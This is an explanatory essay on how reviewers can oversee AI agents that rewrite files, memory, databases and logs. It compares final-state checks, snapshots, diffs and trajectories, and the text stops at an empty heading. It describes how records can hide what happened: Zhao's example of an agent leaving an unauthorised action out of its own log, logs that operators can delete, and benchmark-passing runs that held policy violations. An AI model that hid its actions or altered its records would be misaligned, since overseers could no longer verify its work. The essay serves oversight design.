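# Overseeing AI agents that can rewrite their own earlier work

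## What agents rewrite and what a reviewer is left with

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as editing a file, running a command or querying a database, and it reads the result of each action before choosing the next. The agent can later change most of what it produces along the way. For example, it can rewrite a file, drop a plan, overwrite a note, or delete rows from a database and then restore them. The person who has to judge the work, such as a programmer approving a code change or an auditor investigating a complaint, usually gets the end result and some account of how it came about. Much of the problem of overseeing such agents is deciding how much of the history a reviewer needs and whose version of it to trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists auditability as a goal, meaning that authorised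 parties can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during a run and after it.

### Who can write to what

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent products, defines an agent as a model and a harness. The model produces output, including requests for actions, and the harness is the software that carries out those requests. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds that the harness also determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where its state is stored and when the run may stop. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation, its Claude models request operations on memory files, and the customer's application executes them on storage that the customer controls.

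The operator is the organisation or person that runs the model and harness together and therefore sets the permissions. A monitor is a person, a fixed rule or another model that watches a run and can object to it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, contains a monitor. When a command would need the user's approval, a separate model session checks the exact planned action against a written policy, and a timeout or a garbled answer counts as a refusal.

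Every change is supposed to pass through the harness, but most harnesses give the model a command line. What a command can reach then depends on the rights of the account that runs it and on whether it runs in a sandbox, which restricts access to files and networks. Barbaste and colleagues found that five of the eleven systems ship without a sandbox, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one that users must switch on. They found Codex to be the strictest. Even inside a project folder that the agent may write to, Codex keeps the subfolder holding the version history read-only, so a sandboxed command can change the code but not the record of earlier changes.

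The rules are different for memory files, the notes that carry facts from one session into the next. In Codex, a background agent extracts notes from recent sessions and consolidates them without human approval. Google's Gemini CLI also has a background agent that goes through finished sessions, but it puts its proposals in an inbox for the user to review. The main model may still edit memory files directly.

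The harness writes the log of the run. Claude Code saves each session as a plain-text transcript on the user's machine. According to Anthropic's *claude directory* page, only the operating system's file permissions protect these files. The program deletes them after 30 days by default, and users can shorten that to a day or turn transcripts off. This arrangement is reasonable on a developer's laptop, where transcripts may contain passwords and leakage is the main worry. It is weak for an auditor, because the operator or any process with the user's rights can delete the files. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the log in every one.

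### What changes in the course of a run

An artifact is anything an agent produces or maintains that outlasts a single step. The kinds that agents revise include:

- Files. AiScientist, the research agent in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), edits its code and setup scripts in place. Its designers rely on separate logs to explain the changes and do not keep a version of every file.
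- Plans. The same agent works from an ordered task list with dependencies and next actions, and each new version takes over from the old as the one to follow.
- Memory notes. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, an agent replaces the line "Favorite color: blue" with "Favorite color: green". Unless the operator's application keeps a copy, blue is gone.
- Summaries of long conversations. A model can take in only so much text at once, and in seven of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues studied, a model writes a summary when the conversation reaches a set length. The agent carries on from the summary. Some harnesses keep the original as well: Hermes closes the old session and links a new one to it.
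- Database rows. A flight-booking agent, in an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, may announce that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An agent with the rights to create that row can often cancel it too.
- Version-control history. Programmers save successive states of a codebase as commits, usually with the tool git, which also lets a user replace earlier commits. In April 2026 the built-in instructions of Mistral Vibe, another coding agent, forbade the model to commit on its own. By July they called for commits, with a line crediting a co-author.
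- The run's own log. One Claude Code command deletes a project's transcripts together with its memory files, after listing what will go and asking for confirmation.

Most such revision, including most undoing, is ordinary, useful work and not tampering. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) measured undoing in 121 runs of agents that improve a program over many generations of variants. In the median run, about 30% of added lines exactly matched a line deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically with five iterations between deletion and return. This share rose over the course of the run in 118 of the 121 runs. In *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026), a coding agent revised game strategies over 725 iterations. Thirteen commits restored an earlier strategy, and the agent promoted and demoted one component twice within eight iterations.

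*Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (2026) argues that agents should keep their intermediate work in a form they can revise, because otherwise they must reconstruct lost work before they can correct it. The paper distinguishes updates that add to existing work from updates that supersede it. Superseding updates are harder to review because the reviewer may find only the new version. But a reversal alone is poor evidence of anything, and an overseer who treated every reversal as suspicious would mostly investigate false alarms.

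### One run, four kinds of material

Suppose an agent has to summarise a sales table of 1,000 rows. At 10:02 it removes 40 rows, computes the summary from the remaining 960 and saves it to a file. At 10:09 it restores the 40 rows. The agent may have removed them as duplicates, found that they were genuine and never rerun the summary, or someone may have wanted the quarter's sales to look better. Either way, the table is now the same as it was before 10:02, but the summary covers only 960 of its rows.

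A snapshot is a copy of the state of the artifacts at one moment. A diff lists the differences between two states, the earlier of which is the baseline. A net diff compares the first and last states of a run, so anything the agent made and then undid disappears from it. A step diff covers a single action. The trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs in one run, which Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, write as

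τ = ⟨u₀, (m₁, c₁, o₁), …, (mₖ, cₖ, oₖ), m_final⟩

Here u₀ is the user's request, each round consists of the agent's messages m, its tool calls c and their outputs o, and m_final is the closing message. "Record" is the loosest of these terms. It covers anything kept of a run for later review, whoever wrote it, whether it is everything above or a single paragraph.

| Material | What it holds for the sales run | What a reviewer can learn |
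|---|---|---|
| Final snapshot | All 1,000 rows and the summary file | The summary does not match the table, if the reviewer recomputes it |
| Net diff | No change to the table, one new file | The agent added a summary; the table looks untouched |
| Step diffs | 40 rows out, summary file in, 40 rows back | The agent saved the summary while the rows were missing |
| Trajectory | The request, every message, command and output | Which query produced the summary, and what reason the agent gave for removing the rows |

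A snapshot from another moment would help if it happened to fall inside the seven minutes. A nightly backup would not.

Step diffs and trajectories overlap, but each contains information the other lacks. For example, a trajectory records the command that deleted rows from a table, but not the resulting table. Researchers can often rebuild such missing states by replaying the edits. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) did this for agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and reproduced the agent's submitted change exactly for 96.7% of the trajectories. This was a favourable case because the edits were structured and the starting files were known. Replay would be harder for a live database that other people are also writing to.

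The trajectory also includes the agent's explanations. A message from 10:02 about removing duplicates would give the reviewer a lead, but it would not establish that the rows were duplicates or that the agent thought so. Luo and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's messages with the tool outputs, which can reveal assumptions the agent never tested. In *Information Needs in Code Review*, Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) considered eleven things reviewers want to know about a code change. They judged that a trajectory directly provides only one of them, which agent, model and prompt produced the change, and gives partial information on most of the others.

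Reviewers often get less than a trajectory. Estes and colleagues point out that in conventional code review, reviewers see the diff and the agent's description of it. For the sales run, that would mean one new file and a sentence saying that the agent had summarised the quarter. Commit histories also leave gaps. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a codebase written entirely by AI, could not measure Claude's coding accuracy from the commits, because tests and other checks caught the obvious errors before Claude committed the code, so it had to use the session histories. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) write that a research agent's final report does not by itself show which negative results redirected the work, or whether a later claim depends on an earlier mistake. They add that ordinary coding agents do leave transcripts, diffs and outputs, but a scientist has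 to piece a research record together from them.

### Many histories, one state

The empty net diff is an instance of something general. Write s₀ for the starting state and a₁, …, aₙ for the agent's actions, each of which turns one state into the next. The final state is then

sₙ = aₙ(… a₂(a₁(s₀)) …)

Now insert, anywhere in the sequence, an action followed by its exact reversal. The history is different and sₙ is the same. Since one can repeat this without limit, a final state is compatible with indefinitely many histories, and no inspection of the state alone, however careful, can pick out the one that happened. (Timestamps and similar traces are an exception of sorts, being small pieces of history stored inside the state.)

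How much this matters depends on what the reviewer wants to know. The reviewer can check whether the table holds the right 1,000 rows by looking at its current state. Checking the summary is nearly as easy, since anyone can recompute it from the restored table. Explaining why the summary and the table disagree is harder, because a wrong formula, a filter that excluded refunds, or 40 missing rows could all produce the same bad total. If another department ran its own query at 10:05 and got a wrong answer, the reviewer couldn't find the reason in the final table.

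*Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) points out that an agent can take the expected action while relying on a draft or an expired waiver, and ordinary measures of success will count the action as correct. The paper proposes keeping a register, called "change provenance", of the decisions and tasks that depend on a fact that has since been replaced. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes an open-source research assistant with a lab notebook, applies a simple version of the idea. A notebook entry that cites a figure describes the figure as it was at the time, so the software flags any citation older than the file's latest version. The same rule applied to the sales table would flag the summary, because the table changed at 10:09, after the agent had written the summary. The flag would mean that someone should check the summary, which might still be correct.

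Keeping the history does not fully solve the problem, because someone had to write the history too. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves the corresponding result for records. Suppose an auditor would see identical records in two possible worlds, but a claim is true in one and false in the other. A rule that uses only those records must return the same verdict in both worlds. Either definite verdict would be wrong in one of them, so a rule that never errs must answer "undecidable". In Zhao's example, an agent takes two authorised actions and a third without authorisation, then leaves the third out of its log. Its log is identical to that of an agent that stopped after two. If the actions are emails, a mail gateway outside the agent's control would hold three entries, which would distinguish the two cases. A log can therefore have integrity, meaning that nobody has changed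 its entries since the harness wrote them, but lack completeness because it omits something that happened.

### Four views and where they part

There are four main views on what to do about this. The first is to check only the final state, regardless of how the agent reached it. The benchmark τ-bench does this when it counts a task as solved if the run ends in a state equivalent to a predefined target. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adopts the same test but concedes that the test overlooks matters such as efficiency and the quality of the interaction. The second is to review each change as the agent makes it, so that a reviewer sees the deletion of the 40 rows while they are still missing. The third is to let the agent revise anything but keep the history in a tamper-evident log, which makes later alteration detectable, though not impossible. The fourth is to have a process outside the harness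 keep its own record of the same run, so that the harness's record is not the only one.

An operator can combine these, but each has drawbacks, and which are worth using depends on three questions. If a reviewer can check the result, does it matter how the agent reached it? Do agents actually alter the records of their own work? Should operators stop agents from rewriting earlier work, or let them rewrite it and keep the old versions?

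## Judging the work by its state: final checks and snapshots

A reviewer can find the fault in the sales run by recomputing the summary, without relying on the log or the agent's explanation. This is the main attraction of judging an agent by the state it leaves behind. The wrong total also causes the harm. The 40 rows were missing from the table for seven minutes, but that hurt nobody unless somebody else used the table during that time.

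### The case for checking only the result

An agent can reach a good result in many ways, so a reviewer who insists on one will reject sound work. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers not to enforce a rigid sequence of tool calls on complex tasks, because a model may take an unexpected but correct path. It recommends outcome-based checks, although in its example a language model also judges whether the agent's steps were safe. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DYNSTEER*, add that scoring a run against a single reference path penalises legitimate alternatives, and that scoring each step in isolation adds noise from ordinary retries. Since agents often restore deleted work, step-by-step scoring would produce a lot of that noise. But Shi and colleagues also think final outputs alone don't adequately explain why a long task failed.

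Programs can also check states, so the checks take little effort and are repeatable. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 82 engineering tasks with 640 acceptance criteria, and each task has a program that inspects the final workspace. No language model judges the results, and identical final states get identical verdicts. In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and keep six deliberately broken test files unchanged. It ran a tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid ones. The agent then made new broken files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents differed from the originals and the run ended with nine of ten criteria met. The evaluator could detect this imperfect repair from the final state, without the run's history.

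Reading the agent's account is a poor substitute for this kind of check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies "false success", in which the outcome is silently wrong, and finds that language models acting as judges systematically fail to detect it. Even a reviewer who has the whole trajectory should therefore also check the database.

### How final-state evaluation works

The clearest example of the approach is τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer. The agent talks to this customer, reads a policy document and uses tools to look up or change entries in a database. For each task, human annotators have listed the changes that a correct agent would make. Those changes determine a target database, and the score is

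r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the target and 0 otherwise, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but the policy allows only one of the two. The correct agent makes a single change, the return, and tells the customer two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. It may look up whatever it likes on the way and word its messages as it pleases.

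Because the two databases must be identical, an extra change fails the task just as a missing one does. Other benchmarks test for unwanted changes separately. AppWorld, which has nine simulated apps, has tests for task completion and for unintended changes, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026).

Exact comparison works only if a task has a single right answer. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote the customer's instructions so that the policy and the customer's wishes together allow only one outcome. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates for ambiguities. Even so, *A Matter of TASTE* reports that later researchers found dozens of invalid tasks in the benchmark, which a corrected version fixes. Outside a benchmark, operators rarely have a target state. They have to list properties the result should have, such as a summary that matches its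 table, and they will miss faults nobody thought to test for.

Yao and colleagues, who designed τ-bench, acknowledge that a perfect score may be "necessary but not sufficient". They give the example of an agent that breaks policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. The database looks the same as it would if the customer had confirmed. The benchmark family supports further checks on actions and communication, but *A Matter of TASTE* notes that most tasks leave them out of the main reward.

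*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) tried to measure how much this matters. Cao, Driouich and Thomas ran three models four times on each τ-bench task and had GPT-5 check the complete transcripts against the policy. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as a false statement about the policy or an action the rules did not allow. The share of tasks that a model solved on all four attempts fell from 18–58%, depending on the model and domain, to 2–24% once runs with violations no longer counted.

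I'd read these figures as

 a rough guide, because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents, and because Cao and colleagues also found faults in the benchmark, including contradictory scoring and accidental successes. Many of the violations also lie in what the agent told the customer. A defender of final checks can reply that those messages are part of what the agent delivers, so a better check would cover them as well. That answer works for a false statement about refunds. It doesn't work for the missing confirmation, because a rule that one thing must happen before another concerns the order of events, and the final database doesn't contain that order.

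### Snapshots on a schedule

A final check covers only the state at the end of the run. An operator who wants to know what happened earlier can save copies of the state during the run, most simply at regular intervals, as backup software does.

The chance that such a snapshot reveals a temporary state is easy to work out. Suppose the software takes a snapshot every T minutes, and a state lasts d minutes. Let W be the time from the start of that state to the next snapshot. If the schedule has no connection with the agent's work, W is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and T. The snapshot shows the temporary state if W is less than d, so

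P(caught) = P(W < d) = min(1, d/T)

In the sales run, the 40 rows were missing for seven minutes. If the operator takes a snapshot every 30 minutes, the chance that one shows the missing rows is 7/30, or about 23%. To be certain of catching them, the operator would need a snapshot at least every seven minutes. Agents often work much faster than this one, and if a state lasts only ten seconds, the chance of catching it with 30-minute snapshots falls to about 0.6%.

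If the same thing happened on five days, with a fresh random offset each day, the chance of catching it at least once would be 1 − (23/30)⁵, or about 74%. Scheduled snapshots are therefore better at catching repeated behavior than single incidents. But the offsets have to vary. If the job ran at 10:02 every morning and the snapshots came on the hour and half-hour, none of them would show the missing rows.

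Security researchers faced the same problem in operating systems more than a decade ago. The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls the rest of the machine, so malicious software that alters it can hide from ordinary security programs. Earlier hardware monitors copied the kernel's memory at intervals and checked for changes. *Vigilare* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2012) instead used separate hardware that continuously monitored the data passing between the machine's components. It detected all the short-lived changes in tests without slowing the machine. A snapshot-based monitor on similar hardware missed some of them and reduced performance by as much as 10% on a memory benchmark.

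In a fuller comparison in *Hardware Techniques against Memory Corruption Attacks* (Moon, 2017), a test program made 500 temporary changes of a set length. With a snapshot every second, the monitor caught about half of the changes that lasted half a second and at most 5% of those that lasted less than a twentieth of a second, as d/T predicts. Shortening the interval to a twentieth of a second let the monitor catch every change longer than that, but slowed the benchmark by 17.5% on average.

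The comparison only partly applies to agents. The hardware in these tests monitored regions of memory that should never change, so any change justified an alarm. An agent's workspace is supposed to change, so continuous monitoring would leave the operator with a long history of changes that someone would still have to judge.

### A snapshot after every action

Agents are easier to follow than kernels in one respect. They mostly change things through tool calls, and between calls they wait for the model to choose the next one. An operator can therefore take a snapshot after each call instead of at fixed intervals. Any state that lasts from one call to the next then appears in at least one snapshot, however brief it was. If the agent removes the 40 rows in one call and restores them in another, at least one snapshot will show 960 rows. The snapshots will still miss any state that begins and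 ends within a single call.

Copying everything after every call would be slow, so these systems use copy-on-write storage. The file system stores data in blocks and keeps an index of which blocks make up each file. To take a snapshot, it saves the current index without copying the data. When a program later changes a file, the file system writes the new data to a new block and keeps the old one for the snapshot. The time and storage that snapshots take depend on how much the agent changes, and hardly at all on the total amount of data.

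Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, combine this with saved copies of running programs, since an agent may have started a server or left a computation in progress. Their system, Planarian, takes a snapshot as follows:

1. It waits for any tool calls in progress to finish and holds back new ones.
2. It freezes the programs in the agent's sandbox, so that nothing changes during the capture.
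3. It saves whatever has changed in the programs' memory since the previous snapshot, and takes a copy-on-write snapshot of the sandbox's files.
4. It notes how far the agent has got in its sequence of requests to outside services.
5. It unfreezes the programs, and treats the snapshot as valid only if every part succeeded.

Much of this can happen while the agent is waiting for the model, which hides the delay.

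Planarian can't freeze a database on another machine, so the agent's requests to it go through a proxy. Before each change, the proxy saves the old values of the affected rows, and it records which rows the change touched. To return to an earlier snapshot, Planarian stops the sandbox, reverses the database changes from last to first, restores the files and restarts the programs from their saved memory. In the sales run, the proxy would have saved the 40 rows at 10:02, just before the agent removed them.

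Guo and colleagues measured how much time snapshots add by recording an agent's tool calls and replaying them with and without snapshots, since a model might act differently each time. On nine system-administration tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, they took a snapshot after each tool call and returned to an earlier one at the end. Planarian added about 1% to the completion time, while a baseline that saved a full copy each time added 20%. On 16 tasks that involved building and configuring software, Planarian added under 3% and the baseline added 59%. On 50 tasks with a remote database, Planarian added 3%.

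These tests favour snapshots somewhat, because most of the Terminal-Bench tasks make little use of the file system and a faster model would leave less waiting time in which to take snapshots. Still, for an agent that already runs in a sandbox, slowness is no longer a good reason to avoid taking a snapshot after every action.

AgentRewind, a system described by Zhuang and colleagues, does something similar for files using git. It keeps a shadow repository, a second version history stored outside the workspace and separate from any repository that belongs to the task. After each model call or tool call, just as the next one begins, it commits the workspace to the shadow repository without changing the agent's own files. Each entry in the run's log lists the commits from before and after the call, so a reviewer can go straight from a command to the files it changed. To restore an earlier state,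 AgentRewind compares it with the current one, deletes files that didn't exist then and returns the others to how they were.

Both systems are meant to help agents recover from mistakes, and they seem to do it well. GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% of the 82 engineering tasks with AgentRewind and 62.2% without it. Operators therefore have a reason to install snapshots even if they don't care about oversight.

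Recovery and review need different things from snapshots, though, because returning to an earlier snapshot itself undoes work. When an agent goes back with AgentRewind, the abandoned attempt disappears from the workspace and from the agent's context, apart from a note the agent writes to itself. AgentRewind does start a new log file each time, which records the run and step where the new attempt branched off. Planarian keeps a description of how earlier attempts ended, but it removes from its chain the memory snapshots taken after the point it restored. An operator who wants to use snapshots for review should make sure the system keeps the abandoned attempts.

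### What the snapshots leave out

The two systems cover different things:

| | Planarian | AgentRewind |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The sandbox's whole file system | Workspace files, except secrets, caches and build folders |
| Running programs | Saved with their memory | Not saved |
| Remote databases | Old values of changed rows, if the request goes through the proxy | Not saved |
| Other outside services | Only where a request can be reversed; the prototype handles SQL databases | Not saved |
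| The project's own git history | Saved with the other files | Copied separately, unless it sits at the top of the workspace |

External effects are the hardest to deal with, because restoring a workspace doesn't undo something like a sent email. Planarian's proxy blocks requests that it can't reverse, which is safe but rules out much ordinary work. Planarian's consistency guarantee also depends on nobody else using the same part of the outside service. In the sales example, a snapshot from 10:05 would show why the other department got a wrong answer, but the reviewer would first have to find out that the department had run a query.

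Some of the omissions from AgentRewind's snapshots are sensible. Copying passwords into a second repository would create another place they could leak from, and caches are easy to rebuild. But a reviewer can't see changes to excluded files, including settings files that may affect how a program behaves. AgentRewind also omits empty folders and most file permissions.

If the workspace is itself a git repository, AgentRewind does not save or restore its git history, so commits that the agent made or rewrote stay as they are after a rewind. This gap may matter more in practice than it did in the tests. Only two of the 82 tasks had this layout, but it is the usual one when a programmer starts a coding agent in a project folder.

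Storage is also a problem, because copy-on write saves space only for data that doesn't change. The file system has to keep every overwritten block as long as a snapshot refers to it, so an agent that rewrites a two-gigabyte file from scratch 100 times could leave 200 gigabytes behind. Guo and colleagues measured how long snapshots take, but not how much disk space they fill over weeks of use. An operator will eventually delete old snapshots, and anyone investigating a complaint after that will have only the final state to examine.

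Neither Guo and colleagues nor Zhuang and colleagues address who may delete the snapshots. Keeping them outside the workspace protects them from an agent that is tidying up its files. As with transcripts, though, the agent may still be able to reach them by other means, and the operator can always delete them. An outside auditor who receives a folder of snapshots therefore has to take the operator's word that none are missing or altered.

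## Reviewing each change: diffs

Snapshots also give a reviewer a lot to read. Copies of the sales table from just before and just after 10:02 together contain 1,960 rows, but the reviewer only needs to know which 40 disappeared. A diff lists only those 40.

The best argument for reviewing changes instead of states is that the amount of reading grows with the amount of change, not with the size of the project. If a reviewer has already checked a project of 3,000 files and an agent edits two of them, the reviewer can rely on the earlier check and read only those two. This matters more with agents because they open so many pull requests (proposals to merge a set of changes into a shared codebase) that, according to Estes and colleagues, people merge many of them with minimal review.

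A reviewer can also read a diff before the change takes effect. If someone had needed to approve the deletion at 10:02, they could have questioned it before the other department ran its query at 10:05. When approval happens depends on the product. According to Visual Studio Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, users can require a diff and an approval before an agent saves an edit to a sensitive file. But changes in the editor's list of pending edits are already saved to disk, so a test run uses code that nobody has approved yet.

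A git commit stores the files along with the author's name, the date and a message that can explain the change. But the name can mislead. Farrag (2026) points out in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that pull requests from Claude Code, Codex and, in most cases, Cursor come from the developer's own account, so the account name doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

### How a program finds the differences

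A diff program compares the old and new versions of a file, with no access to the editing that happened in between. It looks for the longest series of lines that appears in both versions in the same order, then marks the remaining old lines as deleted and the remaining new lines as added.

Glodny (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge*, sets out the calculation behind git's default method. Let c(x, y) be the smallest number of deletions and additions that turns the first x lines of the old file into the first y lines of the new one. Then c(0, 0) = 0 and

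c(x, y) = c(x−1, y−1) if line x of the old file equals line y of the new one

c(x, y) = 1 + min(c(x−1, y), c(x, y−1)) otherwise

The 1 stands for deleting or adding one line. At the edge of the table, where x or y is 0, only one of these is possible. The value for the two complete files is the length of the shortest diff, and the path to that value is the diff.

Two files often have more than one shortest diff. If the old file has the lines a, b and the new one has b, a, the program can correctly report either that a moved down or that b moved up. Glodny adds that a longer diff may reflect the actual editing better than the shortest one. Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto (2019), in *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?*, compared two of git's algorithms on 14 Java projects and got different change counts in 1.7% to 8.2% of commits. A reviewer can trust a diff to turn the old version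 into the new one, but it may not show the steps the agent took.

Some databases also support diffs. Dolt, which DoltHub (2022) describes as a version-controlled SQL database, has commits, branches and diffs for its tables. In a database like that, a reviewer could directly compare the sales table before and after 10:02.

### Three edits to one file

Suppose a settings file for the sales summary has three lines: "period = Q3", "refunds = exclude" and "currency = EUR". The user wants the total to include refunds. The agent changes "exclude" to "include", and a reviewer approves the edit. Next, the agent adds a line, "decimals = 2". Then an old test fails because it expects the previous total, and the agent changes "include" back to "exclude".

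| After | Step diff | Diff from the start of the run | Diff from the last reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit 1 | exclude → include | exclude → include | Reviewer approves this version |
| Edit 2 | + decimals = 2 | exclude → include; + decimals = 2 | + decimals = 2 |
| Edit 3 | include → exclude | + decimals = 2 | include → exclude; + decimals = 2 |

At the end of the run, the net diff is one harmless line. The fault is that the refund fix is missing, and a reviewer who reads only the net diff will notice this only if they remember that the fix should be there. The diff from the last reviewed version shows the reversal directly. The step diffs show it too, but few people would read them all in a run with 200 edits.

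The step diffs contain the most information of the three columns, because anyone who has them and the original file can apply them in order and work out the other two.

Coding agents do lose good work this way. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, examined 914 failed runs in which an agent had edited the right functions but submitted an incorrect change. In 266 of them, the agent had edited the relevant file at least three times and none of those edits survived into the final diff. In another 97, the agent overwrote or corrupted an earlier edit that resembled the reference solution. Resemblance means only that more than half of the code's tokens matched, so some of those edits may also have been wrong. But five runs contained a change identical to the reference solution, and all five changes passed the full test suite when Kim and colleagues resubmitted them. A reviewer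 who saw only the net diffs from those runs would not have known that the agent had already found a correct solution.

The net diff is still the right thing to read before merging, because it contains what everyone else will receive, but it can include unneeded code. Across 6,724 agent changes that resolved their issue, *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* counted 2,717 of 15,191 code units, about 18%, as unneeded. The paper drafts, but does not test, an instruction telling agents to revert an edit as soon as the idea behind it fails. If agents followed it, the net diff would be shorter but would omit more of what they did during the run.

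### Choosing the baseline

Git's manual describes its diff command as comparing "two endpoints, not ranges", so someone has to pick the endpoints. The later one is usually the current version. The choice of the earlier one, the baseline, can completely change what the diff shows.

Suppose an agent copies a codebase and adds a file, while a colleague adds a function to the shared original. Comparing the agent's copy with the latest original makes it look as if the agent deleted the colleague's function. GitHub's *About comparing branches in pull requests* explains that pull requests avoid this by comparing the agent's copy with the last version the two have in common. The reviewer then sees only the agent's file, but this diff doesn't show whether the file works with the new function.

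An agent sandbox from TanStack, a maker of software libraries, sets the baseline once, at the latest commit when the session starts. Each time a file changes, the operator's program can request a diff of the total change since that commit. For the settings file, these diffs would match the third column of the table above. Without the decimals line, the last diff would be empty, although the sandbox would still report that the file had changed. An operator who wants step diffs can save the file's content each time it changes and compare each copy with the one before.

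### The same information at different moments

Suppose D is the complete diff between two snapshots, S₀ and S₁. Applying D to S₀ gives S₁, and because D also contains the deleted lines, reversing it turns S₁ back into S₀. The pairs (S₀, S₁), (S₀, D) and (S₁, D) therefore hold the same information. Likewise, for a run of n steps, the first snapshot and the n step diffs hold the same information as all n + 1 snapshots.

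GitHub's *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020) explains that a git commit refers to a full copy of the project, and that git computes a diff only when someone asks for one. Git can compare any two commits this way. Other tools, such as Darcs and Pijul, store the changes instead.

A diff compares two snapshots, so it can't show a temporary state that neither one captured. Step diffs show the missing rows in the sales run only because a snapshot captured the table between the two changes. An operator who already takes a snapshot after every tool call, as Planarian and AgentRewind do, has the data for all the step diffs and needs only a program to display them.

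A diff is equivalent to the snapshots only if it covers everything they cover and the reader also has the baseline. GitHub notes that a patch, a diff sent as a text file, loses the link to the version it came from and is hard to apply to a different one.

People reading a diff quickly notice what is new but easily miss what should have changed and didn't. For example, the step diff from 10:09 shows the 40 rows returning but not the stale summary, because the agent didn't touch the summary.

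### What reaches the diff, and when approval expires

Tools differ in which changes they display. In Visual Studio Code, the list of pending edits covers only changes that the agent made with supported editing tools. It omits changes from terminal commands and scripts, which, according to the documentation, users should look for in the version-control view. Another window lists edits to files outside the project folder, such as the agent's plans, under a separate heading, "Other Files". A reviewer who skips that heading because its contents won't be committed may miss a change of plan that explains the other edits.

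TanStack's sandbox treats files as follows:

| File | What the diff contains |
|---|---|
| In version control, changed | The changes since the session began |
| New, not yet in version control | The whole file as an addition, again after every later edit |
| New, and on git's list of files to ignore | Nothing, though the sandbox reports the event |
| Deleted | The deletion |
| In a folder without git | The whole current file as an addition; nothing for a deletion |

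An empty diff from this tool can mean that git ignores the file, that the file is back in its original state or that the program failed to read it. A reviewer therefore needs the list of events and the error log as well as the diffs.

Agents can also change a file after a reviewer has approved it. In one view of Visual Studio Code, a user can mark a file as reviewed, and the mark disappears if the user or the agent changes the file again. In the settings file example, the mark would disappear at the second edit. This rule is simple and good but coarse, because even a one-word edit to a long file clears the mark.

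GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a similar rule for pull requests. GitHub saves the diff at the moment of approval, and if the diff later changes, the approval lapses and someone has to approve again. The rule is optional, but OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends turning it on, because otherwise buggy or insecure code can reach the main branch after the review. GitHub also offers a milder rule for complex pull requests. Earlier approvals stand, but someone other than the person who pushed the latest changes must approve those changes. GitHub considers the stricter rule safer against unapproved additions. By default, neither rule applies to administrators, so an operator whose agent works under an administrator's account should extend the rules to administrators.

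Frequent re-approval is only bearable if reviewers don't have to start from scratch each time. Git's range-diff command helps by comparing two versions of a series of commits. In GitHub's example, the output marks one commit as unchanged and shows that another has a new message and one extra line.

### Problems outside the changed lines

Reviewers often need to know about code that the diff doesn't contain. In one of Farrag's examples, an agent had changed one file and the reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." The function already existed in a file that the agent hadn't touched.

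Farrag measured how often review comments refer to existing code outside the change. A program extracted the names of files and functions from 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 GitHub repositories, and checked whether each name referred to something that existed before the change and lay outside it. This was true of at least one name in 6.5% of comments. When Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size, only 1.1% to 1.4% of comments matched by chance. The odds of such a reference rose by 35% with each tenfold increase in the number of code files, mostly between small and mid-sized projects. The pattern was similar for pull requests without signs of agent involvement, so this seems to be a general limit of diffs, not one specific to agents.

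The true share is probably higher. In a validation sample, about 82% of the references the program flagged on agents' pull requests were correct, but it found only 59% of the actual references. Correcting for both errors gives a share of roughly 9%. This figure doesn't measure the share of faults that lie outside a diff, because some comments merely mention other code and problems that no reviewer noticed produced no comments.

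The obvious remedy is to show reviewers more. GitHub lets them open the whole file from the diff, which helps with nearby code but not with a function in another folder. For AI reviewers, extra material can even do harm. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests and found that they did worse with added information about the code's structure than with the diff alone. None found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Those were the models of early 2026, and newer ones may well use context better. *AACR-Bench* (2026) offers a plausible explanation: automatically selected extracts are often irrelevant, and then the model reliably catches only what the diff itself reveals, such as spelling errors. It favours reviewers that look up related code when they need it. (Luo and colleagues tested a different addition, the agent's trajectory.)

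### Changes that go wrong together

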